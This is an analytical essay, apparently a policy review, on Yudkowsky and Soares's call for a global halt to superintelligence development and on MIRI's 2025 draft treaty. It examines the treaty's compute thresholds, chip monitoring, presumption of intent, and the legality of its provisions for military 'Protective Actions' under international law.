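The book may also set a later trigger for a strike. In the TIME article, a cluster under construction was grounds for an airstrike. In the book, the start of construction leads to talks, and the powers say they will destroy the data center if the country builds it. Read literally, this would let the country finish building before a strike, which might then come too late to stop a training run. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out an earlier strike and may not have meant the wording to settle the timing.

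The book keeps the 2023 position on nuclear retaliation almost intact, but its tone is softer. The website softens it further, saying force "may be required" and not mentioning nuclear retaliation when it discusses military action. The book says the powers "will have to" destroy the data center. A diplomat who read only the website could reasonably think MIRI's leaders regarded an attack as one option among several.

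Yudkowsky and Soares also kept the idea of attacking countries that never signed the treaty. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* had called this "not a treaty enforcement mechanism". The appeal to self-defence in the 2025 texts partly avoids this objection, because self-defence does not require the other country's consent to a treaty. However, the two sides would disagree about how great a threat the data center poses, and the self-defence argument depends on that.

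### Is a treaty strong enough?

Some reviewers thought the policy too weak. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, a LessWrong contributor with a background in social science and national security wrote that a treaty "cannot do the thing they ask". The reviewer compared the proposal to the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which outlawed war in the late 1920s but failed to prevent it. A closer parallel was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all nuclear projects under a United Nations commission, after which the United States would have destroyed its own bombs. The plan failed in conditions the reviewer considered much more favourable than today's, and the book never mentions it.

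One commenter replied to the review that the comparison with the Kellogg-Briand Pact overlooks the airstrikes. The pact had no means of enforcement, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want a coalition that will destroy a forbidden data center. On the commenter's reading, the minimum policy is for the United States, China and perhaps Russia to agree to bomb any data center they cannot monitor. Such an agreement would be unlikely, on this view, but far easier than creating a world government.

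The failure of the Baruch Plan is harder to answer, because the plan collapsed before there was anything to enforce. In the same discussion, a defender of the book conceded that this failure probably means humanity will fail with AI too, but said the attempt still seemed worthwhile. The hope was that leaders, who often escape the consequences of ordinary wars, would not escape those of a nuclear war or a superintelligence.

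Another commenter asked the reviewer for a better plan. The reviewer had none, but thought that measures proportionate to the alleged danger might include a world government, or a worldwide hunt for people who know how to build advanced AI and refuse to stop. In the reviewer's view, governments would also have to accept a nuclear war with China if necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares already accept the risk of nuclear war, so the reviewer's stronger objection is that the great powers would never agree to begin.

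### Would states cheat?

The website has more on secret projects. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they are not experts in international law and offer their proposals as first drafts. They propose stopping production of new AI chips, and expect that even an advanced country would probably need more than ten years to copy the existing supply chain.

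Existing chips would be hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military bunker whose diesel generators could probably power about 10,000 advanced chips. A long training run there would need roughly one tank truck of fuel a day, and a run on 200,000 chips would need 20 trucks a day. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments could probably find every relevant data center as long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train.

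That is more than 12,000 times the book's limit of eight. Scher and Thiergart had been a little more optimistic, estimating that a search might succeed at about 50,000 chips, but that is still roughly 6,000 times the limit. Inspectors could close this gap inside member countries, but not in a country that refused to join. The coalition would therefore enforce a much looser limit on countries outside the treaty than on its own members, and those countries could use the difference to continue their research.

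The coalition's own members might also cheat. Nuclear arms control has mostly let the major powers keep their arsenals, whereas the ban would require the United States and China to give up a technology that both are pursuing. Yudkowsky and Soares count on leaders to see that a secret project would kill them too. The strongest countries are all on the same side in the book's example, so it offers little guidance on how to respond if one of them breaks the ban.

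In the website's list of questions for *Chapter 13*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that monitoring cannot last forever and that humanity will need some other way out.

### The costs and the unproven premise

Other reviewers found the policy too harsh. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called it "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and predicted that a research ban enforced by militarised international bodies would put the world on a permanent war footing. The reviewer also worried that the book's warnings might inspire terrorism, but noted a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares tell desperate readers that violence would be ineffective. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, more mainstream AI safety organisations think that governments could not carry out the eight-GPU policy and that it would wreck the world economy if they did. Transformer's *Book Review* called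 the remedies draconian but understandable given what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

On the website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology and use it on much less dangerous things. Every American state, for example, requires a licensing exam for hairdressers. They think medicine, housing and nuclear power are overregulated, and they present the AI ban as a rare exception that most people would barely notice. Mowshowitz, who does not endorse the ban, thought it would restrict practical freedoms less than Britain's Online Safety Act does. These replies are more convincing for the limit on chips than for the research ban, which would make it illegal to publish certain ideas. They also leave the worry about a war footing largely unanswered, because the coalition would have to stay ready to attack for as long as the halt lasted.

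Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had not proved their central claim about extinction. He thought less drastic measures could also be valuable, particularly if superintelligence turned out to be fairly easy to control, but added that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Mowshowitz thinks extinction is probable but not certain. He wants governments to develop the ability to agree on and enforce a treaty in case they need one.

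Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to wait for proof because nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous. This is a good reason to set strict limits early, when the main downside is slower progress, but a weaker reason to bomb a nuclear power, because the attack could start a war that kills enormous numbers of people. Even a government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone would have to estimate how likely a particular data center was to produce it.

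## The September 2025 draft treaty: what it bans and when a violation begins

The book and its website do not specify exactly what a country would have to do to break the ban. MIRI's Technical Governance Team tried to settle this in a fifteen-article draft treaty, published on the book's website in September 2025. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, many people, including members of the US House of Representatives and Senate, had asked which laws would help. MIRI saw a choice between modest bills that could serve as stepping stones and measures that would address the core problem but be harder to pass, and it had much more to say about the second kind.

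The drafters wrote for a world whose leaders already accept that superintelligence is dangerous. They call the text a starting point and say they are not policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes. MIRI describes the draft's numbers as best guesses that a real treaty might leave to its annexes. Notes after each article explain the drafters' choices and cite precedents, mostly from nuclear and chemical arms control.

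### Which training runs are illegal

Article I bars states that join the treaty from developing or deploying superintelligence, or trying to, and requires them to stop anyone else in their territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, Article I also forbids work that materially advances AI toward superintelligence. Later articles specify that work.

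Article IV sets the treaty's central limits, which apply to the size of training runs. MIRI would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, whereas they can estimate how much computation (FLOP) a training run will use before they start.

| Training run | Rule in the September draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
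| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The party reports the run before it starts; the treaty's agency may monitor, refuse or pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is less than a tenth of what GPT-4 required. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the permitted amount. Post-training means further training of a finished model, and the draft applies the term to any training of a model that existed before the treaty. Between 50 and 100 such models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Governments cannot recall the ones whose weights are public, so the draft would let people keep using them but not alter them much.

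A new International Superintelligence Agency would oversee the runs in the middle band. A party must give the agency the training code and allow its staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, but the agency can extend its review any number of times. MIRI's notes describe this as "reporting but not approval". In practice it is close to a licence, since the agency can refuse a run when it has not seen enough of the data, and can pause a run if the model develops worrying abilities.

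The agency could also exempt some larger runs, such as those for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, if two-thirds of its 15-member Executive Council agreed. Yudkowsky had considered an exemption for biology in 2023 but was willing to drop it.

### Declaring the chips

Article V requires parties to declare every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips and to open it to monitoring, because limits on training would be hard to enforce if thousands of chips could sit in private warehouses. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together on the same job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would stay within the limit, but adding a third in the same building would exceed it.

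Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The limit of 16 is twice the one in the book. The drafters seem to have raised it late, since Scher (2025) still put the limit at eight in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* MIRI thinks 16 is probably safe for some time, but mentions eight as a possible future limit.

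Parties have 120 days to find their clusters, move them into declared facilities and send the agency a register, which they must update at least every 90 days. They must give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip counts as working until the agency certifies its destruction. Companies may keep ownership of their chips. They may also keep running existing services if the agency can verify what the chips are doing. Otherwise, the operator must switch the chips off.

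MIRI's notes acknowledge that the register has another use, since chips kept in a few known places are easier to destroy if a party persists in breaking the treaty. The notes cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which confined the country's working centrifuges to two sites, Natanz and Fordow. Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. A government that distrusts the other parties could take this precedent as a reason to hide some of its chips.

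### How long a forbidden run takes

The cluster limit and the training limits are meant to work together. An H100 can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of their top speed, the length of a run in seconds is:

FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4)

Sixteen chips therefore perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would take 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10²² FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters and adds MIRI's estimate of how easily governments could find them.

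| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | How easy to find, according to MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

MIRI's own figures for 16 chips are 7.3 days and two years, because it assumes the chips run at 50% of top speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. The treaty counts every 8-bit operation in full, so using lower precision saves a developer time but does not increase the allowance.

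On either set of figures, an undeclared cluster just under the limit could reach the reporting threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the ban threshold. A cluster of 16 chips would need roughly 2,500 years to match the largest known training run, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Better algorithms would shrink that margin, as they would for the book's eight chips.

The limit does not stop a government from training on a large hidden cluster. With 10,000 chips, the government could complete a banned run in three days. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably locate a data center of that size, although Scher and Thiergart earlier put the detectable size at about 50,000 chips. A cluster of 1,000 chips is more troubling because it could reach the banned level in a month, and even MIRI is unsure whether anyone would find it.

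Article X provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. A majority of the Executive Council must approve each one, and the host country must then admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the council approved an inspection on the first day of a three-day run, the inspectors could arrive in time. But someone would have to notice the run almost immediately, and the host country must accept the members of the team. No party has to admit more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changes the number.

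Satellites and spies may not reveal what is happening inside a military base, so the draft treaty also relies on informants. Parties must protect people who report violations and offer them and their families asylum. An engineer who believes a secret project might kill everyone has an unusually strong motive to report it.

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and 10,000 chips would need about four years to match the largest known training run. Inspectors could therefore miss the moment when a run became illegal and still stop it well before it reached that size. How much time they have depends on how much computing power a superintelligence requires, which nobody knows.

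### The presumption of intent

Under Article II, AI development that exceeds the limits in Article IV without the agency's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Article XII then allows parties to act against work with that aim, by means that range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

Under the presumption, a government has to show only that the training run was too large and that the agency had not authorised it, and inspectors can establish both from code, records and chips. Otherwise, it would have to show what a foreign developer intended to build, which it probably could not do. The clause also removes an obvious excuse for a government caught with a secret training run, which could otherwise claim to be building a translation system.

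However, some of those governments might be telling the truth. MIRI considered even the frontier models of 2025 not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, though they were trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that secretly trained a translation model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be breaking the rules, but it would be very unlikely to destroy humanity. The treaty would still presume that the company was pursuing a system that could. Article II gives the company's government no specific way to rebut this presumption, although a party can contest the accusation through the treaty's dispute procedure.

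The clause covers only breaches of Article IV. A party that hides 10,000 chips past the 120-day deadline violates Article V, but this creates no presumption about its aims. Other governments would need separate evidence, or would have to argue that nobody hides so many chips for an innocent purpose. Yudkowsky's 2023 trigger came earlier, at the construction of a cluster.

Article IV also leaves unclear whether "the limits" include the duty to report runs above 10²² FLOP. If they do, the presumption could apply within an hour to a secret run on 10,000 chips. If they refer only to the bans, it would apply after about three days, or about seven hours for post-training. A real treaty would have to settle this, because the answer affects how soon other countries may consider force.

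Nothing in the clause restricts it to parties. If a country that never joined trained a model in a way that was legal under its own laws, the parties would still assume that it was trying to build superintelligence. Article I obliges the parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop such work in non-party states.

The thresholds can change quickly. If waiting would create a security risk, the agency's Director-General can alter them immediately for 30 days, after which the change needs a majority of the Executive Council. With the minimum ten members present and voting, six votes would be enough. This speed is useful if someone discovers a much more efficient training method, but it also lets one official temporarily widen the range of activities that the treaty presumes to be aimed at superintelligence.

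### Pressure without force

The draft's main inducement to join is access to chips. Under Article VI, the agency tracks each new AI chip from fabrication to its installation in a declared data center, and any factory it cannot monitor must stop making them. The draft normally allows parties to sell chips and chipmaking machines to each other, but not to non-parties.

Parties would also need the agency's authorisation to sell non-parties advanced chips other than AI chips, which the draft defines as those made with 28-nanometre or more advanced processes. That could give the parties influence even over a country with no AI industry. A non-party could still rent AI chips in a party's monitored data centres over the internet, though MIRI suggests that parties could end this too if they needed more pressure.

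The drafters are more cautious about factories than about chips. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep producing new ones for much longer. A country might join the treaty, build its own supply chain and then leave. The agency would therefore assess each sale of chip-making equipment, even between parties to the treaty, based partly on the risk that the buyer would withdraw.

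These measures would have much more effect on a country that depends on imported chips than on one that already has large stocks or can make its own. They would work only if nearly all the important suppliers joined. That is easier to achieve because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Taiwan's disputed status would make it harder for Taiwan to join, so MIRI suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

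A party that suspects another of cheating would use the procedure in Article XI, which gives the accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The drafters halved the ten days allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention because AI work moves quickly. They add that five days may still be too long, and 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run before the explanation was due.

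If the explanation does not resolve the matter, the complaining party can take it to the Executive Council. A council majority that finds a violation can require more monitoring, order the violator to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend the forceful measures in Article XII. No member has a veto, so the council could rule against the United States or China, though either country might refuse to surrender its chips.

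### Can fixed limits survive better algorithms?

In 2023, Yudkowsky asked for a cap on computing power that would fall over time, but did not suggest a number. The September draft has numbers for almost everything, so a government could check whether a planned data center or training run would be legal, and critics can dispute specific figures.

One objection is that the ceiling is too low to be politically credible. A commenter on LessWrong noted that the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, while California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. MIRI's ceiling is 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The commenter, who wanted the proposal to succeed, suspected that legislators had chosen their thresholds for political reasons. One of the drafters agreed and said that MIRI had concentrated on safety.

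The November revision kept the same limits. MIRI's later paper, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff, where a driver who does not know how far away the edge is should brake. The drafters admit that even a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is "a gamble".

Better algorithms make a fixed compute ceiling riskier over time. The drafters imagine a treaty taking effect in one to two years. Even if algorithmic efficiency only triples each year, a rate they think recent progress exceeds, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then achieve what had previously required between 3 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper figure exceeds the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both near the frontier in 2025. A ceiling meant to stay below current models might therefore allow better ones by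 the time the treaty takes effect.

FLOP counts also don't capture improvements in training data, and researchers know less about how computing power used after the initial training, or while a model is answering questions, affects its abilities. Two models trained with the same number of operations may differ greatly in ability. MIRI acknowledges these limits but still prefers a rough measure that inspectors can apply before training to an exact one that would be available too late.

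The draft treaty's first remedy is to keep adjusting the thresholds. Under Article XIII, the agency can test models from declared training runs and use the results to decide whether the thresholds need to change. Inspectors would probably also keep a list of algorithms that existed before the treaty and reject any declared run that used a newer one.

The second remedy is to slow the improvement itself. Article VIII restricts five kinds of research:

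- better or more efficient methods for creating frontier models
- training spread across many sites, or designed for consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips
- more powerful or efficient chip designs

The agency would allow some of this work under monitoring and ban the rest. Parties could not fund, teach or publish banned research, and would have to punish people who conducted it. MIRI cites the American law on nuclear secrets, which classifies certain information from the moment anyone thinks of it. MIRI acknowledges that the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

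Enforcing a research ban is harder than counting chips. Article IX lets the agency interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters find the small size of the field somewhat reassuring, since the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could explore a new approach to AI without attracting attention. Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

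Watching people may also become insufficient. MIRI's notes are based on the models of August 2025, which did not obviously seem able to advance work toward superintelligence on their own. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at leading companies. Inspectors would now also have to check what existing models were working on, which MIRI considers much harder than detecting a training run.

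Another LessWrong commenter thought that superintelligence might be possible with only 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 at full speed could perform in about 27 hours. The agency could lower its thresholds to that level but could not realistically monitor every such chip, so the commenter wanted a plan that did not depend on monitoring them all. MIRI's two remedies are useful only if superintelligence still requires far more computing power than this and the research ban keeps it that way. In July 2026, Scher and colleagues still believed that their revised agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately, but they warned that advances in AI could make it less effective.

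## Article XII of the September draft: when force is allowed

If a country ignored the limits on chips and training, the September draft would let other countries sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware involved. Article XII calls these measures Protective Actions. Yudkowsky's 2023 article covered force in a few lines, whereas Article XII has nine paragraphs on who may use it, when and how. These paragraphs settle many questions he left open, sometimes by allowing more than he asked for.

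### Who may act, and on what evidence

MIRI's *Article XII* starts from self-defence. The parties would recognise that superintelligence developed anywhere on Earth threatens all of them, and that Article 51 of the United Nations Charter gives states a right to defend themselves. Because the danger could arise quickly and on an enormous scale, self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". On this account, a state that destroys a data center is using a right it already has. However, the next paragraph "authorizes" Protective Actions, as if the permission came from the treaty. The difference matters if the Charter does not allow such attacks.

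A state may act on "credible evidence" that someone is violating any of six articles by working towards superintelligence, or imminently intends to do so. These articles contain the basic ban and the rules on training runs, chip clusters, chip production, monitoring of chip use, and restricted research. The draft does not define credible evidence or specify who must judge it, so a government could rely on its own intelligence agencies.

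The work must also be aimed at superintelligence. The draft presumes this aim for an oversized training run, but the acting state would have to infer it for other violations. The rules on inspections are not among the six articles, so a party that turned inspectors away would break the treaty without giving the others grounds for an attack. They would probably still suspect it of hiding something.

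The target may be a party, a non-party or a private group. A government could in principle attack a company's data center in a country that was complying with the treaty and knew nothing about the project. But any Protective Action must be necessary and proportionate, and an attack would hardly be necessary if the host government was willing to close the site itself.

Any party may act alone, without a vote. The Executive Council can recommend Protective Actions at the end of a dispute, but parties don't have to wait for its recommendation. MIRI hopes the treaty's short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but concedes that no treaty can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires.

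### What must come first, and what force may include

Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort. Outside "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", states must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft does not specify how many of these a state must try or for how long. A government could announce a visa ban, wait a week and argue that it had complied, though the council might later decide that its attack was unnecessary.

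The permitted measures include cyberattacks, intercepting or seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. States may also disable other facilities that directly enable AI development, which could mean a chip factory or perhaps a power station. The article does not rank these measures, but the proportionality requirement should favour the mildest one that would work.

The acting state must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This protection is weak because the state can set it aside whenever the mission requires. Losing a data center can cause considerable harm. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), some banks in the Emirates reported outages, and Amazon advised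 customers to back up critical data and move their work to other regions. In 2021, a fire at a single French data center took down more than 3.6 million web pages.

Just Security, an American law and policy site, treats as unsettled when a data center used by civilians becomes a lawful target and what precautions an attacker must take. The treaty might reduce this problem inside member countries, because it asks them to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. MIRI's reason is that mixed sites are harder to monitor, but a separate site is also easier to destroy without disrupting civilian services such as banking. A country outside the treaty would have no such duty, and could put its AI chips next to a hospital's servers to discourage an attack.

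### Limits, public aims and review

A Protective Action may serve only to prevent superintelligence. The article forbids states from using one as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military goals. It also prohibits permanent occupation, but a temporary occupation might still be legal, and a government might want one to remove thousands of chips.

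The acting state must publish a statement when it begins, or as soon as security permits. The statement has to:

- explain the protective purpose
- identify the activities and assets under attack
- set out the conditions for stopping
- promise to stop once they are met

If the government under attack believes the statement, it could learn what it has to give up and that its cities and leaders are not targets. The acting state does not have to publish its evidence.

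The acting state must end its action if the treaty's agency certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, if the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or if the acting state concludes that the threat has abated. The agency can thus halt an operation it had no power to prevent, although its inspectors would first need access to the site.

Other parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or an act of aggression, and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. The promise binds even the party whose data center has just been destroyed, which is a lot to expect of a government, especially one that denies the accusation.

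The Executive Council reviews every Protective Action afterwards and reports to a conference of all the parties, a step that Scher and colleagues dropped in November. If the council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same measures as for other violations, including extra monitoring, surrender of AI hardware and a call for sanctions, but none of these compensates the victim. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include the states most capable of a long-range strike, hold five of the Executive Council's 15 seats. The draft does not stop a member from voting on its own conduct, though the other members could outvote it.

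### Leaving the treaty does not end the threat

Article XV lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, wording borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under that convention. During those months, the departing state must help the agency certify that the state will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to agency-approved sites abroad or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other states may still use force against it on the same grounds.

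Under the draft, departing states acknowledge that their cooperation helps everyone avoid using Article XII. MIRI notes that these obligations go further than any it can readily find in the withdrawal clauses of earlier treaties. A country that met them could still leave, but it would lose most of what it might hope to gain by leaving. A country that intended to keep its chips would have little reason to give a year's notice.

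MIRI cites North Korea as a precedent. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and the Security Council then imposed sanctions through Resolution 1718. But North Korea was still a member of the United Nations, so the Council's authority came from the UN Charter, not the treaty it had left. The Council also did not authorize airstrikes, and MIRI acknowledges that the sanctions failed to end the nuclear programme.

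MIRI mentions several ways to make withdrawal from the treaty harder that don't involve an attack. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centers. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Countries could keep important hardware in a third country, where others could confiscate it if its owner withdrew. MIRI left these out of the draft because it wanted only minimal methods of deterrence, although a remote switch seems a much milder threat than an airstrike.

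### Why the drafters put it in writing

MIRI acknowledges that similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated. It chose to be explicit because the treaty depends on deterrence, which works better when everyone knows what will happen. Deterrence also has to work on leaders who wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them, and who might therefore ignore arguments about extinction. Yudkowsky had made a similar case for clarity in 2023.

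MIRI's other reason is that a treaty cannot restrict force without mentioning it. By naming Protective Actions, the drafters could require a public statement, forbid conquest and provide for review. These restrictions are the best argument for mentioning force, since states sometimes bomb each other's weapons programmes whether or not a treaty mentions it. But governments would have to ask their legislatures to ratify a text that allows any other member to attack their country, and a vaguer treaty might attract more signatures.

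### What is narrower and what is wider than in 2023

The table compares Article XII with Yudkowsky's article and his replies to critics.

| Point | Yudkowsky, March 2023 | September draft, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be targeted | A country outside the agreement, even a nuclear power | Parties, non-parties, former parties and private groups | Wider |
| What triggers action | Intelligence that a country is building a GPU cluster | Credible evidence of work aimed at superintelligence that violates one of six articles | Narrower for chips, wider for research |
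| Who decides | A coalition, with no procedure | Any one party | Wider |
| By what means | Conventional airstrike | Cyberattack, seizure, military strike or other disablement | Wider, with milder options |
| What must be tried first | A public declaration | Sanctions, diplomacy or similar, except in emergencies | Narrower |
| What limits and review apply | Data center as target; no first use of nuclear weapons; no review | Necessity, proportionality, no conquest or regime change, public aims, later review | Narrower |
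| How much escalation is accepted | Some risk of nuclear exchange; a strike despite threats of nuclear retaliation | Not stated; parties promise not to retaliate | Unclear |

The extension to restricted research is the most surprising. A few people working on a more efficient training method may not have a cluster that could be bombed. Article XII lists measures against computers, hardware and facilities, but it introduces the list with "such as", so the list is not complete. Israel's attacks on Iran in June 2025, which MIRI cites as a precedent, targeted nuclear scientists as well as buildings. Nothing in the draft suggests that MIRI wants anyone to kill AI researchers, and the requirement to minimise civilian harm weighs against it, but a real treaty would need an outright ban on such killings.

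Extending the rule to members closes a gap in the 2023 proposal, which did not address signatories that cheat. It also makes the rule more equal, since the United States and China would face the same penalty as everyone else, at least in principle.

Article XII does not mention nuclear weapons. It makes no exception for countries that have them, and it omits the word "conventional", which Yudkowsky had used in 2023 to rule out nuclear first use. Proportionality would exclude a nuclear attack on a data center in almost any imaginable case. The draft gives less guidance on whether states should strike when they expect nuclear retaliation. In a note on Article I, MIRI compares creating a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange and says states must treat it accordingly, which suggests that the drafters would accept considerable risk.

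### Self-defence without an armed attack

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack. Article XII therefore depends on a right to act before an attack, and lawyers disagree about how far that right extends.

The legal scholar Marko Milanovic distinguishes three positions on when states may use force, according to Middle East Eye. The strictest allows force only after an attack. A middle position also allows a state to use force to prevent an imminent attack. The most permissive would let states act against threats that may arise later, which Milanovic says most international lawyers consider "legally untenable".

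The traditional test for an imminent attack comes from the *Caroline* affair, a nineteenth-century dispute between the United States and Britain. The need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, explains that lawyers now read imminence to mean either that an attack is about to happen or that a state has reached the last window of opportunity to prevent one.

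The idea of a last window for action suits MIRI's argument, since a strike may be useless once developers have copied a dangerous model. But according to a discussion of Iran on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the other government must also have irrevocably committed itself to an attack, and force must be the last feasible way to stop it.

A strike on a training run might meet the timing condition but would usually fail the commitment condition. The government in Yudkowsky and Soares's book hopes for riches and does not plan to attack anyone. The harm would come from a machine that does not exist yet and its makers expect to be friendly. The legal argument would be stronger against a government that wanted superintelligence in order to conquer its rivals, the case that worries Hendrycks and his co-authors. Article XII does not distinguish between the two cases, and it uses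 "imminently" to describe the start of the AI work instead of the start of an attack.

Showing that the technology could destroy another country does not help either. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) recalls that, after Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the United States held that a country's ability to destroy its neighbour did not, on its own, entitle the neighbour to strike first. In Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025), Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany similarly consider it unlawful to attack in anticipation of a threat that is not imminent, even if it endangers a state's existence.

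A state that uses force also has to justify it. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) places the burden on Israel and the United States to show that their strikes on Iran met the conditions for self-defence. The September draft's presumption of intent lightens this burden. The treaty's own council might accept the presumption, but a country that never accepted it could fairly ask for proof.

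### Could the treaty change the rules?

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on a country that has not joined it. The wording of Article XII is therefore awkward, because a non-party cannot be "in violation of" limits it never accepted. A non-party and its allies outside the treaty have also not promised to tolerate Protective Actions.

The parties cannot agree to override the Charter, because Article 103 gives it priority over their other agreements. D'Alessandra adds that the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that it applies to every state. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void. A court might save the treaty by reading Article XII as permitting action only where the Charter already allows self-defence, but the parties would then lose most of their power to act early.

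Other members could face contradictory obligations. Article I of the draft requires them to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against non-parties. But D'Alessandra explains that if a strike counted as aggression, general international law would forbid them from assisting it and require them to cooperate in ending it.

Article XII has a firmer legal basis between members, because a state can consent to foreign military action on its own territory. A government that ratified the treaty would arguably have given that consent in advance. It is much less certain that the consent would still count if the government withdrew it when an attack was imminent.

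### What the precedents support

MIRI's oldest military example is Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, which followed Iraq's failure to cooperate with UN weapons inspectors. The bombing resembles a strike on a member that breaks the treaty. But the Security Council had imposed disarmament obligations on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and the attackers relied on the Council's resolutions. According to Just Security, the United States made the same kind of argument for its 2003 invasion and did not claim a right of preventive self-defence. A country that had never signed an AI treaty would be in a different position, unless the Security Council had ordered it to stop.

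The Stuxnet worm, which reportedly came from the United States and Israel, shows that governments can sabotage a weapons programme without bombing it. It is weak evidence of a legal right to do so, because states establish new rules partly by asserting them in public, and no state publicly claimed such a right in this case.

The June 2025 strikes on Iran are the most recent of MIRI's precedents and the most contested. Israel attacked first, and the United States bombed nuclear sites nine days later. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the Emirates condemned Israel's operation, while the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence. Cohen and Shany were among the scholars who defended the operation, but they argued that Israel was already at war with Iran and its allied militias, which would not justify striking a country at peace.

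In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, rejects the self-defence argument for attacking Iran because negotiations were still under way and there was no open sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack. He also finds no general right to bomb another country's weapons programme. In his view, the force was clearly excessive if the aim was only to set back the nuclear programme and bring Iran to negotiate, since Israel also targeted military leaders and the campaign came with implicit threats of regime change. If he is right, the attacks on Iran, one of MIRI's main precedents, would have broken Article XII's own limits.

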